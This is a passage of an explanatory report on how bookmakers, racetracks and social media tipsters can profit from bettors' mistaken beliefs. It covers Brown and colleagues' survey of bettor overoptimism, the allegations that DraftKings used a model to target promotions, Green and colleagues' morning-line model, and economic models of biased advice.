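Each extra leg compounds her advantage, but it also makes winning so much rarer that she has to stake far less. Whelan finds that single bets are best when each leg has less than about a one-third chance of winning, and two legs are best when the chance is between one-third and one-half. Five legs make sense only if each has a chance of about 70% or more. These thresholds barely change with the size of her advantage or her dislike of risk.

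Most of the individual bets in real parlays have an even chance of winning or less. Bettors' confidence in their own picks is therefore not enough to justify the parlays they buy, at least under the standard economic model of choice. They may misjudge how the odds combine, or they may enjoy a small chance of a large win. Only the misjudgment is a mistake, and revenue figures don't show which reason led people to bet.

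### What bettors expect to lose

Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025), in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, measured the mistake directly by comparing each participant's predictions with their betting records. The participants were frequent bettors who completed three surveys over two months and had to link their betting accounts to the study.

The average participant expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents per dollar staked. After adjusting for luck and careless survey answers, the researchers estimated that 10% of participants were too optimistic by more than 20 cents per dollar and 9% were too pessimistic.

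People who bet on parlays were much more overoptimistic than other bettors. Parlays may confuse people about their chances, or they may attract people who are already confused. The experiment did not determine which, and the answer matters for policy. When Brown and colleagues assumed that parlays cause the excess optimism, their estimate of the benefit of a special tax on parlays became large.

Participants also had some trouble with self-control. The researchers offered a bonus for betting less in future and asked people how much they valued it. Someone who expects to bet more than she would like should value the bonus at more than it pays, because it also helps her bet less. Participants valued it 12% more than they would have without self-control problems. In money terms, this was a much smaller problem than overoptimism.

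From these estimates, Brown and colleagues calculated that the best uniform tax would be 4.97 cents per dollar staked, more than twice the average rate in 2023, and would cut betting by 31%. The tax makes up for a cost that bettors overlook, but it falls on people who already understand their chances too, so it achieves only about half the benefit of a policy that could target each person's error exactly. The 4.97-cent figure depends on a model of how bettors respond to prices, so it is less certain than the 7.5-cent loss.

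A cheaper remedy would be to show bettors their own results, as some bookmakers have begun to do. In the experiment, giving participants a summary of their past returns did not make them less optimistic, because the average participant already had a fairly accurate view of their past losses and still expected to do better next time. A bookmaker can therefore show customers their records without losing much of the income from their optimism.

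The researchers also prompted some participants to decide whether to set binding limits on their future betting. The prompt helped a little, but many people who thought they had a self-control problem still chose not to set limits. Survey answers suggest that they wanted to stay flexible.

The participants bet heavily, were better educated than a representative sample of weekly bettors, and showed less bias in their survey answers. Brown and colleagues therefore consider their estimates conservative for weekly bettors. The estimates are less informative about someone who bets a few dollars on the Super Bowl.

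### Rewards for losers, limits for winners

A bookmaker can also raise its margin by turning away skilled bettors. Suppose 90% of the money comes from people who win half their point-spread bets, and so lose 4.5% of what they stake, while the other 10% comes from skilled bettors who win 55% and gain 5%. For every $100 staked, the bookmaker makes $4.05 from the first group and loses $0.50 to the second, leaving $3.55. If it turns the second group away, it keeps the $4.05, which raises its profit by 14% without any change in its prices.

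In October 2026, CBS News' *Online betting companies lavish losers with rewards while capping winners* described how betting companies give extravagant perks to customers who lose large sums and limit how much winners can bet. The limits also give a bookmaker more room to shade its prices.

The rewards usually come through VIP programmes, which give customers a personal host. According to the Wall Street Journal's *A Psychiatrist Tried to Quit Gambling. Betting Apps Kept Her Hooked* (2025), companies record how long customers spend on an app, what they bet on and how much they lose. Hosts can see when customers last played and offer them credits to bring them back. The psychiatrist received tens of thousands of dollars in credits from DraftKings and other companies, which kept her playing long after she wanted to quit.

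In *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP* (Pearson and Alcantara, 2026), Jake Pearson, a reporter at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, describes losing $10,000 while imitating a compulsive gambler. DraftKings invited him to become a VIP after one week. The day after he lost $1,800 on basketball in one night, the company sent him an email welcoming him to its "VIP Showcase." The law required DraftKings to send the first responsible-gambling prompt he saw, and his betting had not triggered it.

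*He Lost Everything Betting on Sports — Except for VIP Perks at DraftKings* (Pearson, Simani and Park, 2026) describes Joe Early, who staked more than a million dollars over two years, lost more than $100,000 and reached the company's second-highest VIP level. DraftKings says it sent him hundreds of responsible-gambling messages. Early does not remember any of them interrupting his betting, and points out that he was receiving many promotions at the same time.

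The cases of these two customers and the reporter show how an ordinary loyalty scheme can go wrong in betting, but not how often companies reward people who are in trouble. A bookmaker's most valuable customers are those who lose most, so a scheme that rewards valuable customers will favour the heaviest losers unless someone designs it not to.

### The allegations against DraftKings

The most serious recent claims concern automated targeting. On 19 September 2026 the New York Times published an investigation of DraftKings based on internal documents and interviews with former employees. Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026) reproduces parts of it. Jayden Butts, a former data analyst, said he tested a machine-learning model that scored customers each week on their "elasticity". He said the core question was "Is this person going to give us more than we're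 ..."

For example, a $10 free bet is worthwhile for the company if it leads a customer to lose more than $10 that she would otherwise have kept. According to the newspaper, customers with below-average scores were due to receive fewer incentives, leaving more for those who lost more when they got promotions.

The company built this model for its online casino, where blackjack and digital slot machines give players much less reason than betting on football does to overrate their skill at forecasting. Some of the extra losses may therefore have come from compulsion or enjoyment rather than mistaken beliefs. DraftKings allegedly began building similar models for sports betting around the same time, in mid-2023, but the public descriptions of them are less detailed.

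Former employees also said that DraftKings shelved a model that could have predicted which customers would develop a gambling problem. Jake Shannin, who worked on it, said that even simple rules did better than guessing. His team was due to present the model to company officials in early 2025, but the meeting was cancelled. Lori Kalani, the company's chief responsible gambling officer, agrees that its leaders decided against using predictive technology for this purpose, but says they did so because they judged that it "wasn't evidence-based" and that the existing system was better.

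On 30 September, a customer from West Virginia sued DraftKings in federal court in Massachusetts. The case, *Vest v. DraftKings*, is a proposed class action, meaning that he wants to represent other customers too. Levine (2026) explains in *DraftKings AI Lawsuit Over Targeted Gambling Promotions* that the complaint takes most of its account of the model from the Times, so it adds little independent evidence. Its legal argument is new, however. In its privacy notices, DraftKings says that it may use customers' information to assess whether they are "responsibly playing", and the plaintiff alleges that the company broke this promise by using the information to find people likely to keep losing. He says he received about 70 messages from DraftKings in roughly 30 days, including offers sent after he had gone a few days without betting. As of 5 October, the court had not certified a class or ruled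 on any of the claims.

In response to the reporting, the Massachusetts Gaming Commission told its staff to question DraftKings and to survey how every licensed bookmaker uses AI (Tupikova, *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report*, 2026). Maine's regulator stopped short of a formal investigation, saying that it was monitoring the use of AI "locally and nationally" (Tupikova, *Maine Has No Rule on AI in Gambling*, 2026).

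Louisiana took the most concrete step. *Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings* (Pearson, 2026) reports that the state's gambling board put off renewing the company's five-year licence and granted a four-month permit while investigators looked into the issues. None of these steps is a finding that DraftKings did anything wrong.

In a reply to three members of Congress, DraftKings denied targeting customers who were likely to lose. It did not provide the figures on losses and revenue that would help test this, according to Tupikova's *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors* (2026). Kalani told the Times that DraftKings' tools are no different from those other companies use to market their products. Its chief executive, Jason Robins, called the newspaper's stories about the company "slanderous" (Gonzalez, *DraftKings CEO Says New York Times Has Been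 Writing 'Slanderous' Stories*, 2026).

Kalani's comparison with ordinary marketing is fair as a description of the technique. Many companies predict who will respond to a discount and send it to those who will bring in the most extra profit. But the extra profit from a casino customer is the extra money she loses. A model that maximises this profit will therefore select the customers whose losses will increase most, whether or not anyone at the company set out to find losing customers. If the former employees' account is accurate, it is better evidence of deliberate targeting than a price study can provide, but it covers only promotions, not whether DraftKings shades its odds.

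### Is betting paid entertainment?

The industry's broader defence is that people who lose money get entertainment in return. "It is for entertainment. It is not for wealth creation," Joe Maloney, president of the Sports Betting Alliance, a trade group, told CBS News. Maloney also said that problem gamblers are few and that customers can set their own limits on bets and deposits. Kalani makes a similar argument about customers who bet within their means. On this view, a 7.5% loss is the price of the entertainment rather than a mistake.

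This may well be right for most customers. BNN Bloomberg's *sports betting apps are even more toxic than you thought* (2024) cites a study in which the median gambler deposited only $136 over five years. Someone who spends that much to make games more exciting has not lost much, even if she misjudges the odds. The same article reports falling credit scores and more bankruptcies where online betting is legal, but these figures don't settle the argument either, since people can knowingly take a risk that turns out badly.

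The experiment bears on the argument more directly, because participants reported what they thought they were paying. Unlike a cinema-goer, who knows the price of her ticket, the average participant thought the entertainment was free. Had they known the real cost, some would have gone on betting and others would have bet less, so these frequent bettors' losses cannot simply be taken as a measure of how much they enjoyed it. This weakens the industry's case as it applies to heavy bettors, the customers who matter most to its revenue.

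It does not refute the case entirely. Brown and colleagues' model includes a genuine taste for gambling, and more than two-thirds of the betting would continue even with the tax they recommend.

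## What happens when racetracks and tipsters profit from bad predictions?

American racetracks and social media tipsters publish predictions, and both can earn more when the people who trust those predictions lose. They resemble a company that sells forecasts more closely than a bookmaker does, because a bookmaker can profit from its customers' mistaken beliefs without telling them what to believe.

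### Pooled betting and the morning line

American racetracks use parimutuel betting. All the money bet on which horse will win a race goes into one pool. The track takes a fixed share, and the people who backed the winner divide the rest in proportion to their stakes. If the pool holds $100,000, the track takes 17%, and $10,000 was bet on the winner, each dollar bet on that horse returns $8.30. The track's income depends on how much people bet, not on which horse wins.

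Because the odds keep changing until the race starts, early bettors don't know what a winning bet will pay. To help them, the track's oddsmaker publishes a forecast of the final odds, called the morning line. A horse listed at 30/1 should pay a profit of $30 per dollar bet if it wins. The morning line appears online, in the printed race card and on the track's betting board, but has no effect on payouts. Green, Lee and Rothschild (2019) argue in *Parallax and Tax* that the morning line still makes money for the track because some bettors believe it.

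Green and colleagues set out to explain the favourite-longshot bias, which economists have known about for decades. Griffith's *Odds Adjustments by American Horse Race Bettors* (1949) is an early study of it. In Green and colleagues' data, a dollar bet on an even-money favourite returned 85 cents on average, while a dollar bet on a 30/1 horse returned 63 cents. The track's fee can't explain the gap because it is the same for every horse in the pool.

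### How a bad prediction raises the track's income

The model has two groups of bettors. Credulous bettors believe a horse's published chance of winning is its true chance. They bet first, and enjoy betting enough to accept losing the track's fee on average. Informed bettors know the true chance, bet last and refuse any bet that loses money on average. State rules fix the fee, but the track can refund part of it to informed bettors. Real tracks do this through online betting companies for people who bet large amounts.

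In Green and colleagues' example, two horses race and the fee is 20%. The favourite's true chance of winning is 0.6, but the track publishes 0.5.

The credulous bettors split their money evenly, so a winning $1 bet on either horse would return $1.60. They expect to get back 80 cents per dollar on either horse. In fact, a dollar bet on the favourite would return an average of 96 cents (0.6 × $1.60), and a dollar bet on the long shot 64 cents.

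The favourite is now a good bet for anyone who gets a refund of more than 4 cents per dollar. The track earns the most by offering informed bettors a refund of 12.8 cents. They then bet on the favourite until its average return falls to 87.2 cents, when the return and refund add up to $1. By that point, they have bet 11.2 cents for every dollar bet by credulous bettors. The track keeps 7.2 cents of each dollar the informed bettors bet, so it earns an extra 0.8 cents for every dollar from credulous bettors.

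| | Track publishes 0.6 | Track publishes 0.5, before informed bets | Track publishes 0.5, after informed bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return on the favourite | 80 cents | 96 cents | 87 cents |
| Average return on the long shot | 80 cents | 64 cents | 71 cents |
| Track's income per dollar from credulous bettors | 20.0 cents | 20.0 cents | 20.8 cents |

The informed bettors only break even, so the extra 0.8 cents comes from the credulous bettors, who now lose 20.8 cents per dollar, more than the fee the state allows. If the track had published the true chance, a bet on either horse would have returned 80 cents per dollar. Informed bettors would then have needed a refund of the whole fee, and the track would have earned nothing from them.

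In general, if σ is the fee, *p* the true chance and *q* the published one, the track's income per dollar from credulous bettors is

σ + (1 − σ)[1 − (√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)))²].

The squared sum equals 1 when the published chance matches the true chance, and it shrinks as they move apart. In the example it is 0.990, which is 0.010 below 1, and 0.8 × 0.010 gives the gain of 0.8 cents. The gain grows roughly with the square of the error, so it is very small when the error is small. Publishing 0.4 instead of 0.5 doubles the error and raises the gain to 3.2 cents.

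Unlike Levitt's bookmaker, the racetrack never has money at stake in which horse wins. It profits from the disagreement its own forecast creates among its customers, and the informed bettors carry the risk.

### The cost of being found out

Taken literally, the formula tells the track to give the favourite no chance at all, which would bring in 68 cents per dollar. But bettors who notice that they have been misled may look for forecasts elsewhere, move to another track, stop betting or become better informed. Green and colleagues therefore subtract a cost that rises with the gap between the published chance and the true one. In the simplest version, the cost is

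c[p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))],

where *c* reflects how badly a given error damages future business. A small distortion is profitable only if *c* is less than half of 1 − σ, or 0.4 in the example. For an illustration, the paper sets *c* at about 0.27. Publishing 0.5 then costs the track 0.54 cents in future business, leaving a net gain of 0.27 cents.

Green and colleagues prove that if the cost of inaccurate predictions to the track rises steeply enough for large errors, the track does best to underrate favourites and overrate long shots, which is what real morning lines do.

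This is the most speculative part of the model, because the paper has no data on how quickly misled bettors leave. With *c* at 0.27, the most profitable forecast for a favourite with a 60% chance is roughly 15%, which few racegoers would believe. The cost formula can explain the direction of the errors but can't reliably predict their size.

Green and colleagues suggest that tracks with poor prospects will mislead bettors more, since they have less future business to lose. Their example is Canterbury Park in Minnesota, where on-track betting fell between 2015 and 2016. Horses listed there at 15/1 won half as often as the odds implied, and none of the 97 listed at 30/1 won. But at the average rate for all the tracks, only one of those 97 would have won, so the second figure is unremarkable. One struggling track is also very little evidence for the idea.

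### Thirty racetracks

Old morning lines are hard to find, so Green and colleagues collected new ones each morning for 17 months between 2016 and 2018. Their data cover 30 tracks, 30,631 races and 238,297 starts, where a start is one horse running in one race. They converted the odds into chances of winning by assuming that bettors care only about average returns.

| Morning line | Starts | Implied chance of winning | Share that won |
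|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | 557 | about 40% | 56% |
| 30/1 | 7,869 | about 3% | 1.1% |
| 50/1 or longer | 588 | about 2% | 0.3% |

The morning lines are meant to forecast the final odds, but they also did this poorly. Horses listed at 30/1 started the race at more than 50/1 on average, and those listed at 1/1 started at 1/2. In a separate sample of 6,500 races, the odds were close to the morning line half an hour before the start. They then moved away from it, faster as the race approached, because late money went mostly to favourites. The model predicts this pattern if early bettors trust the morning line and informed bettors wait.

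The most important evidence comes from comparing tracks. Tracks that published accurate morning lines had little or no favourite-longshot bias in their final odds. Where the morning lines were more distorted, people who bet at random lost more, with a correlation of −0.63 across the 30 tracks. A random bettor's loss ranged from the fee alone to twice the fee, depending on the track.

Bettors put about two-thirds of their money on "exotic" bets, such as naming the first two horses in order. Errors compound in these bets as they do in parlays. Picking two horses at random in this way lost 33 cents per dollar, although the average fee was only 21 cents.

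The model predicts average returns from the morning lines alone. For bets on a horse to win, its predictions were off by 3.8 cents on average. A model in which bettors overweight small probabilities was off by 7.0 cents, and one in which they enjoy risk was off by 9.2 cents. Both of those models had a parameter that the researchers could adjust to fit the data.

The estimates of what tracks earn from the distortion are much less stable. In a May 2019 draft, Green and colleagues put the gain at up to 12% of a track's income from credulous bettors. By October 2019 they had changed how they estimated informed bettors' beliefs, and the maximum had risen to 25%. When they also let informed bettors consider factors such as weather and race length, those bettors supplied between 31% and 68% of each track's gambling income. That range can't measure what tracks earn by misleading people, because bettors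 with better information would bet against the crowd even if the morning line were perfectly calibrated.

The gain at the typical track is probably smaller, judging by industry figures. At a conference in 2012, a horsemen's association estimated that high-volume betting companies supplied just under 20% of all the money bet. If these companies' customers paid the full fee, they would add about 25% to what tracks earn from everyone else. Refunds return much of that fee, so the actual gain must be well below 25%, and tracks would earn some of it even without any distortion.

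### Custom, caution or profit?

Green and colleagues became more cautious in their claims about motives as they revised the paper. In the abstract of the first version, *The Favorite-Longshot Midas* (2018), they wrote that the bias "results from profitable deception". In the 2019 versions, they wrote only that the evidence is consistent with such a scheme, and acknowledged that it doesn't establish intent.

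Oddsmakers have given other reasons for avoiding extreme odds. Some described an "unwritten rule never to quote odds larger than 30 to 1", or said they did not want to single out a horse too clearly. The oddsmaker at Arlington Park, near Chicago, wrote that nobody in the job wants to list a horse at 30/1 and see it start at 5/1. Less extreme odds also make a race look more competitive, which may attract bettors of every kind.

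Custom and caution could easily produce the figures in the table above. If oddsmakers rarely list odds longer than 30/1, the horses listed at 30/1 will include many with almost no chance. Similarly, if they are reluctant to list strong favourites at very short odds, those favourites will win more often than their odds imply.

A cap on the odds could create differences between tracks. A track with many hopeless horses would have a more distorted morning line, and if people everywhere overbet them, random bettors would also lose more there. Green and colleagues checked this by adjusting each track's returns to the same mix of final odds. The correlation barely changed, at −0.61, so the mix of horses is probably not the explanation.

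Green and colleagues have a weaker answer to the possibility that bettors influence the morning line. An oddsmaker's job is to predict how the public will bet, not which horse will win, so at a track whose regulars love long shots, a good oddsmaker would list long shots at shorter odds than they deserve. Distorted lines and mispriced bets would then occur together even if nobody believed the lines. This can't explain all of the correlation, because the morning lines are more compressed than the final odds they are supposed to predict, but it could account for some of it. Green and colleagues reply that bettors' tastes would have to vary a great deal from track to track for no obvious reason.

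The timing also counts against a deliberate scheme. The remark about the 30/1 rule comes from a 1978 article, but refunds for large bettors only emerged with online betting, so oddsmakers were avoiding long odds well before the refunds that make the practice profitable in the model. Tracks may have kept an old custom because it turned out to be profitable or because nobody complained, much as The Weather Channel may have kept its faulty software. Data from a track that changed its oddsmaker or dropped the cap would be a better test than a comparison of 30 tracks with different customers.

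The favourite-longshot bias also has several explanations that involve no misleading forecast. Snowberg and Wolfers find evidence that bettors misperceive small probabilities. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?* (2008), bettors have private information and all bet at the same time. Heavy betting on a horse then means that many people had good news about it, but bettors learn this only from the final odds, when it is too late to bet again. Favourites therefore win more often than the final odds imply.

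*Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets* reports a strong bias in bookmakers' odds for 150,000 ordinary football bets on a home win, an away win or a draw. It finds none in Asian handicap bets on the same matches, which give one team a notional lead and trade in a highly competitive market. Misperception of small probabilities alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but differences in competition could.

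Comparisons between countries offer the morning-line theory some support. Tracks in Hong Kong, Japan and New Zealand publish ratings instead of forecast odds, and studies of pooled betting there have found no favourite-longshot bias. The May 2019 draft also argued that prediction markets show no reliable bias because the companies running them make no predictions. Whelan and his co-authors have since found losses on cheap contracts on Kalshi, which weakens that argument. Long shots can evidently be overpriced without a morning line, although a distorted one may still make the problem worse.

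### Tipsters who earn from their followers' losses

The incentive is much easier to establish for tipsters because it is in their contracts. A tipster on social media gives away predictions with a link to a bookmaker, which pays the tipster for each follower who opens an account through the link. According to the BBC's *The social media tipsters who win when you lose* (2016), the payment is either a fixed sum or, more often, around 30% of the follower's losses. Chris Meredith, who reviews tipsters for a website, told the BBC that about half of online tipsters had a deal with a betting company. Many did not mention the deal on their accounts.

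The revenue share applies to everything the follower bets on that account, including bets unrelated to the tips. The Irish Times' *How online tipsters make a profit when punters lose* puts the share at 20% to 40% and says the payments continue indefinitely. An employee of a large tipping company told the newspaper that the company made €70,000 to €90,000 a month from customers' losses.

When followers win, the bookmaker deducts the tipster's share of the loss from the tipster's account. The tipster never has to repay this money in cash. Some bookmakers carry the deficit forward until followers' later losses cover it, which is called negative carryover. Others cancel it at the end of the month. In November 2026, iGamingFirms' *Sports Betting Affiliate Programs* (2026), a trade guide to eight such schemes, still included negative carryover among the terms it compared.

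A tipster's incentives depend on whether the bookmaker carries a deficit forward to the next month. Suppose a tipster earns 30% of followers' losses, and the followers win £1,000 in May and lose £1,000 in June. If the bookmaker carries May's deficit forward, the tipster earns nothing over the two months. If the bookmaker cancels it, the tipster earns £300 although the followers broke even. A tipster whose deficits are cancelled therefore gains from large swings in followers' results as well as from their losses, and bets at long odds produce the largest swings.

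### Can a tipster pick losers on purpose?

Charlie, a 19-year-old tipster with more than 70,000 followers, told the BBC that some of his rivals encouraged followers to keep reinvesting their winnings, with the aim of turning £25 into £1,000, and then deliberately lost the last bet to collect a bigger share of the losses. Charlie had a 30% deal himself but said his image mattered too much to him to let it affect his tips.

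The alleged trick pays the tipster less than it seems to. A follower who turns £25 into £400 and then loses everything has lost only £25 overall. If the bookmaker carries forward the deficit from the follower's wins, the tipster earns 30% of £25, or £7.50, the same as if the first bet had lost. The tipster earns 30% of the full £400, or £120, only if the bookmaker cancels that deficit before the final loss. Late losses also pay the tipster more if new followers have joined with large stakes of their own.

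The owner of InPlay Man, a tipping account that had given up its deals with bookmakers, told The Irish Times that it is "just as hard to purposely tip losers as it is winners". For simple bets, this is largely right. If the odds are accurate apart from a 4.5% margin, a bettor loses 4.5% on average on either side of a point spread, so a tipster with no special knowledge can't pick a worse side.

But a tipster can choose a worse type of bet. A five-leg accumulator, the British and Irish name for a parlay, loses 20.6% on average if each leg has the same margin as the simple bet. On a £10 stake, a tipster with a 30% share earns about 14p on average from the simple bet and 62p from the accumulator. The tipster needs no forecasting skill to earn this, and can sincerely hope that the accumulator wins.

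Followers like accumulators too. The tipping company's employee said that they nearly always lose but are the most popular tips because they offer the biggest wins, while few people follow tips at short odds. The newspaper found a firm with almost 600,000 Twitter followers promoting a 103/1 accumulator on a page with 17 advertisements for bookmakers. A tipster who posts whatever attracts the most interest will therefore end up posting more of the bets that lose followers the most money, even without intending to mislead them.

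### How advertised bets perform

*Assessing the bets advertised on Twitter by gambling operators and gambling affiliates* (Houghton and Moss, 2022) tracked the bets posted by ten accounts over two weeks. Some accounts belonged to bookmakers and others to affiliates, which are tipsters and websites paid to refer customers. Both groups advertised around 140 bets a day, and a winning bet would have returned six times the stake on average, but affiliates repeated each bet three times as often.

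Only one bet in five won. Someone who staked the same amount on every bet would have lost 12% of the money on the affiliates' bets and 20% on the bookmakers' own. Houghton and Moss also simulated followers who chose bets at random from the list, and found that 30% of them were in profit after 14 bets but only 19% after 140.

These poor returns don't show that affiliates choose bad bets on purpose. Most long series of bets lose because of the bookmaker's margin, which is higher on long-odds bets. Affiliates' bets also did better than those of the bookmakers, who keep a larger share of every loss. But with about 2,000 bets in each group at such long odds, luck alone could move each figure by around five percentage points, so the eight-point gap may be due to chance.

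To detect shading, a researcher would need to compare tipsters on different contracts. If tipsters who received a share of revenue recommended worse bets than those who received a flat fee, and similar tipsters changed their tips after changing contracts, the contract would be the likely cause. Houghton and Moss's comparison of affiliates with bookmakers can't detect shading, since both earn money when customers lose.

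### Would the followers have lost anyway?

Joseph Buchdahl, a betting analyst who has long worked as an affiliate, defends the contract on different grounds. He tells visitors to his website that he earns money from their losses. He told The Irish Times that if a customer is going to lose €100, it makes no difference to them whether the bookmaker keeps it all or gives €30 to an affiliate. He sees a moral problem only when affiliates use misleading information to make people lose more.

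Buchdahl is right that splitting a loss does not increase it. But the defence only works if the customer would have lost the same €100 without the tipster, and there is little good evidence on that. *Tipsters and Addiction in Spain* (2021) surveyed 613 people and concluded that trust in tipsters leads young people to bet. However, it relies on correlations and young people's own views, and keen gamblers may be more likely to follow tipsters in the first place. Research published by Britain's Gambling Commission found that tipsters appeal mainly to people who already gamble. One participant said that a tipster's winning run "massively influences you", so tips may make existing gamblers bet more even if they recruit few new ones.

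Gambling Research Australia (2024) describes a similar gap in research on betting companies' direct marketing. Studies consistently link exposure to this marketing with gambling harm, but only a few small ones have tested whether it causes the harm. The report's explanation for why there are so many affiliates is better supported: anyone can start such a business cheaply, commissions are generous, and Australia requires neither a licence nor checks on who is giving the tips.

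## Why do competition and reputation often fail to correct biased advice?

Competition and reputation can correct biased advice if users leave a tipster whose tips keep losing and move to an honest rival. Whether they do depends on what they can observe and what they want to hear. Economists have modelled several ways this can fail, and research on financial advice and weather forecasts gives some idea of which failures matter in practice.

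### Advice from someone with a known bias

Users are safest from deception when they know which way an adviser leans. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this case. The adviser knows something the user doesn't and can say anything without penalty, and the user can't check what she hears. Economists call this cheap talk. The paper shows that the adviser will reveal only a range in which the truth lies. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in one of the proofs, but the theorem stands.

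Suppose a client asks an adviser what fraction of her savings to put into shares. The best fraction for her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the adviser knows it. He earns more when she buys shares, so he wants her to invest a fraction 0.1 higher than is best for her. Each of them suffers a loss that grows with the square of the gap between the fraction she invests and the fraction that is best for them.

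Suppose an adviser wants an investor to invest a fraction of her money that is 0.1 higher than is best for her. If she followed his advice exactly, he would add 0.1 to every figure. Since she knows this, she would subtract 0.1, so he would add 0.2, and she could soon learn nothing from exact figures. She can still learn from vaguer advice. He says "low" if the best fraction is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above, and she invests the middle of that range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. When the best fraction is exactly 0.3, he wants her to invest 0.4, which is 0.25 from both, so he doesn't mind which message he sends. Below 0.3 he prefers "low" and above it he prefers "high", so he has no reason to lie.

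A third message would not fit. For the adviser to stay honest, each range has to be wider than the one below it by four times his bias, or 0.4. Two ranges with widths of 0.3 and 0.7 fit between 0 and 1, but three would need a total width of more than 1.2. With a bias of 0.01, seven ranges would fit, and a bias of 0.25 or more would make the advice useless.

| | Client's average squared error | Adviser's average squared miss |
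|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| Biased adviser, sceptical client | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Biased adviser, trusting client | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| Honest adviser, trusting client | 0.000 | 0.010 |

The sceptical client is not deceived, and on average she invests the right amount, 0.5. But she loses detail that the adviser could have given her. The adviser also loses, and would be better off if he could commit to telling the truth.

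The trusting client does better than the sceptical one, even though the adviser exaggerates to her every time. Advice that is always slightly too high leads to smaller errors than the two vague messages the sceptical client has to rely on. This holds only for small biases. With a bias of 0.4, the trusting client's average squared error would be 0.117, and she would do better to ignore the adviser.

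A provider can systematically push users in one direction only if some of them take its advice at face value, as the credulous bettors do in Green and colleagues' racetrack model.

### The cost of contradicting a user

Users often can't tell how good an adviser is, so they judge partly by whether the advice sounds right. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) model news outlets that slant their reports for this reason, even though the slant can leave everyone worse off, including the outlets.

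Take a fan who is 80% sure that her team will reach the playoffs. She thinks an adviser is equally likely to be perfect or to be right only 70% of the time. A perfect adviser would predict the playoffs 80% of the time. The weaker one would do so 62% of the time, either by being right when the team makes it (0.8 × 0.7) or by being wrong when it doesn't (0.2 × 0.3). If the adviser predicts the playoffs, the fan's belief that he is perfect therefore rises from 50% to

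0.8 / (0.8 + 0.62) = 56%.

If he predicts that the team will miss out, it falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.38), or 34%. She is reasoning correctly, because a surprising prediction is more likely to come from an adviser who makes mistakes.

At the end of the season she can judge him by the result. She then puts the chance that he is perfect at 59% if he was right, whichever prediction he made, and at zero if he was wrong.

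A perfect adviser who knows that the team will miss the playoffs thus loses 22 points of trust by saying so instead of agreeing with her, and benefits only once the result is known. If he wants only her trust, and she takes his predictions as honest, telling the truth is worthwhile only if there is at least a 27% chance that she will check the result. Many predictions are less likely than that to be checked; few people, for example, go back to an article about where house prices will be in ten years.

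Checking results does less to improve the weaker adviser's predictions. If his evidence suggests the team will miss the playoffs, its chance of making them is still 63%, because the fan's initial estimate of 80% outweighs his unreliable evidence. His best yes-or-no prediction is still yes, even if she is certain to check, so she never learns that the odds have got worse. For her to learn this, he would need to be able to say "63%" and to have his income or standing depend on a proper scoring rule.

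A competitor can help if it has its own evidence. Suppose the fan also hears from a second, honest adviser of the same uncertain quality. If the team is going to miss the playoffs, the second adviser will probably say so too, which makes the first one's bad news more believable. The perfect adviser's expected penalty for telling the truth then falls from 22 points to about 2.5. Gentzkow and Shapiro also predict less bias when consumers get independent evidence about the truth, and find that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias. Two apps that display the same bookmaker's odds would not help in this way because they share the same evidence.

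### When users want to hear good news

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, users want accurate information and would gain from knowing who provides it. In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) assume instead that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed but dislike heavy slanting.

Suppose that all of a team's fans expect 10 wins, while the evidence points to 8. If fans dislike slant and disagreement equally, a forecast of *n* wins costs them

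(n − 8)² + (n − 10)²

in displeasure. An honest forecast of 8 costs them 4, while a forecast of 9 costs only 2. A website with no competitors will therefore publish 9 and charge as much as fans will pay. With two competing websites, both publish 9 and the price collapses. Competition has saved the fans money without making the forecast more accurate, because a website that switched to 8 would lose its readers. If readers wanted only information, even a monopoly would publish 8.

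When readers disagree, competition can make the slant worse. Suppose their expectations are spread evenly between 6 and 10 wins. A single website that wants to serve them all aims at the middle and publishes 8. Two rival websites move apart, because both can charge more if they aren't competing for the same readers. One slants towards 5 and publishes 6.5, while the other slants towards 11 and publishes 9.5. Both 5 and 11 are more extreme than what any reader believes.

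Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that news outlets slant stories by leaving out facts rather than inventing them. Outlets on opposite sides leave out different facts, so someone who reads both can largely undo the slant. Accuracy therefore depends more on having customers who disagree than on having many firms. An app used only by one team's supporters lacks that safeguard, and so do its competitors if they serve the same supporters.

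In this model, a provider's reputation can be entirely accurate and still fail to correct the bias, because readers know from experience how much they enjoy each outlet and return to those whose slant they like.

There is evidence that newspapers cater to their readers' political biases. *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) estimated demand for American daily newspapers and found that readers prefer news slanted towards their own ideology. Newspapers responded strongly to these preferences, which explained about 20% of the variation in slant, far more than the identity of the owner did. Most of the variation had some other cause. Readers may be less willing to pay for news that flatters their views when they are about to bet on it.

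### Why competitors don't warn customers

Competitors may keep quiet when a firm exploits its customers' mistakes, even though exposing the firm seems like an easy way to advertise. Gabaix and Laibson (2006) explain why in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, using a hotel as an example.

In the example, a room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests who don't plan ahead spend another $20 on parking, telephone calls and room service, which cost the hotel nothing to provide. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $80, so Hilton just covers its costs.

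A rival hotel chain, Transparent, could charge $100 with all extras included and warn travellers about Hilton's charges for them. But a traveller who understands the warning would do better to book Hilton's $80 room, bring a mobile phone and take a taxi instead of renting a car. Even counting $10 for the inconvenience, she spends $90, which is less than Transparent's $100. Transparent's advertisement has helped her and cost Hilton $20, but has won Transparent no business. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing", in which teaching customers about a mistake makes them less profitable for every firm, including the one that taught them.

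Hilton's careless guests pay for the careful ones' discount, and Hilton makes no excess profit. An industry's firms may therefore be exploiting their customers even if profits are low.

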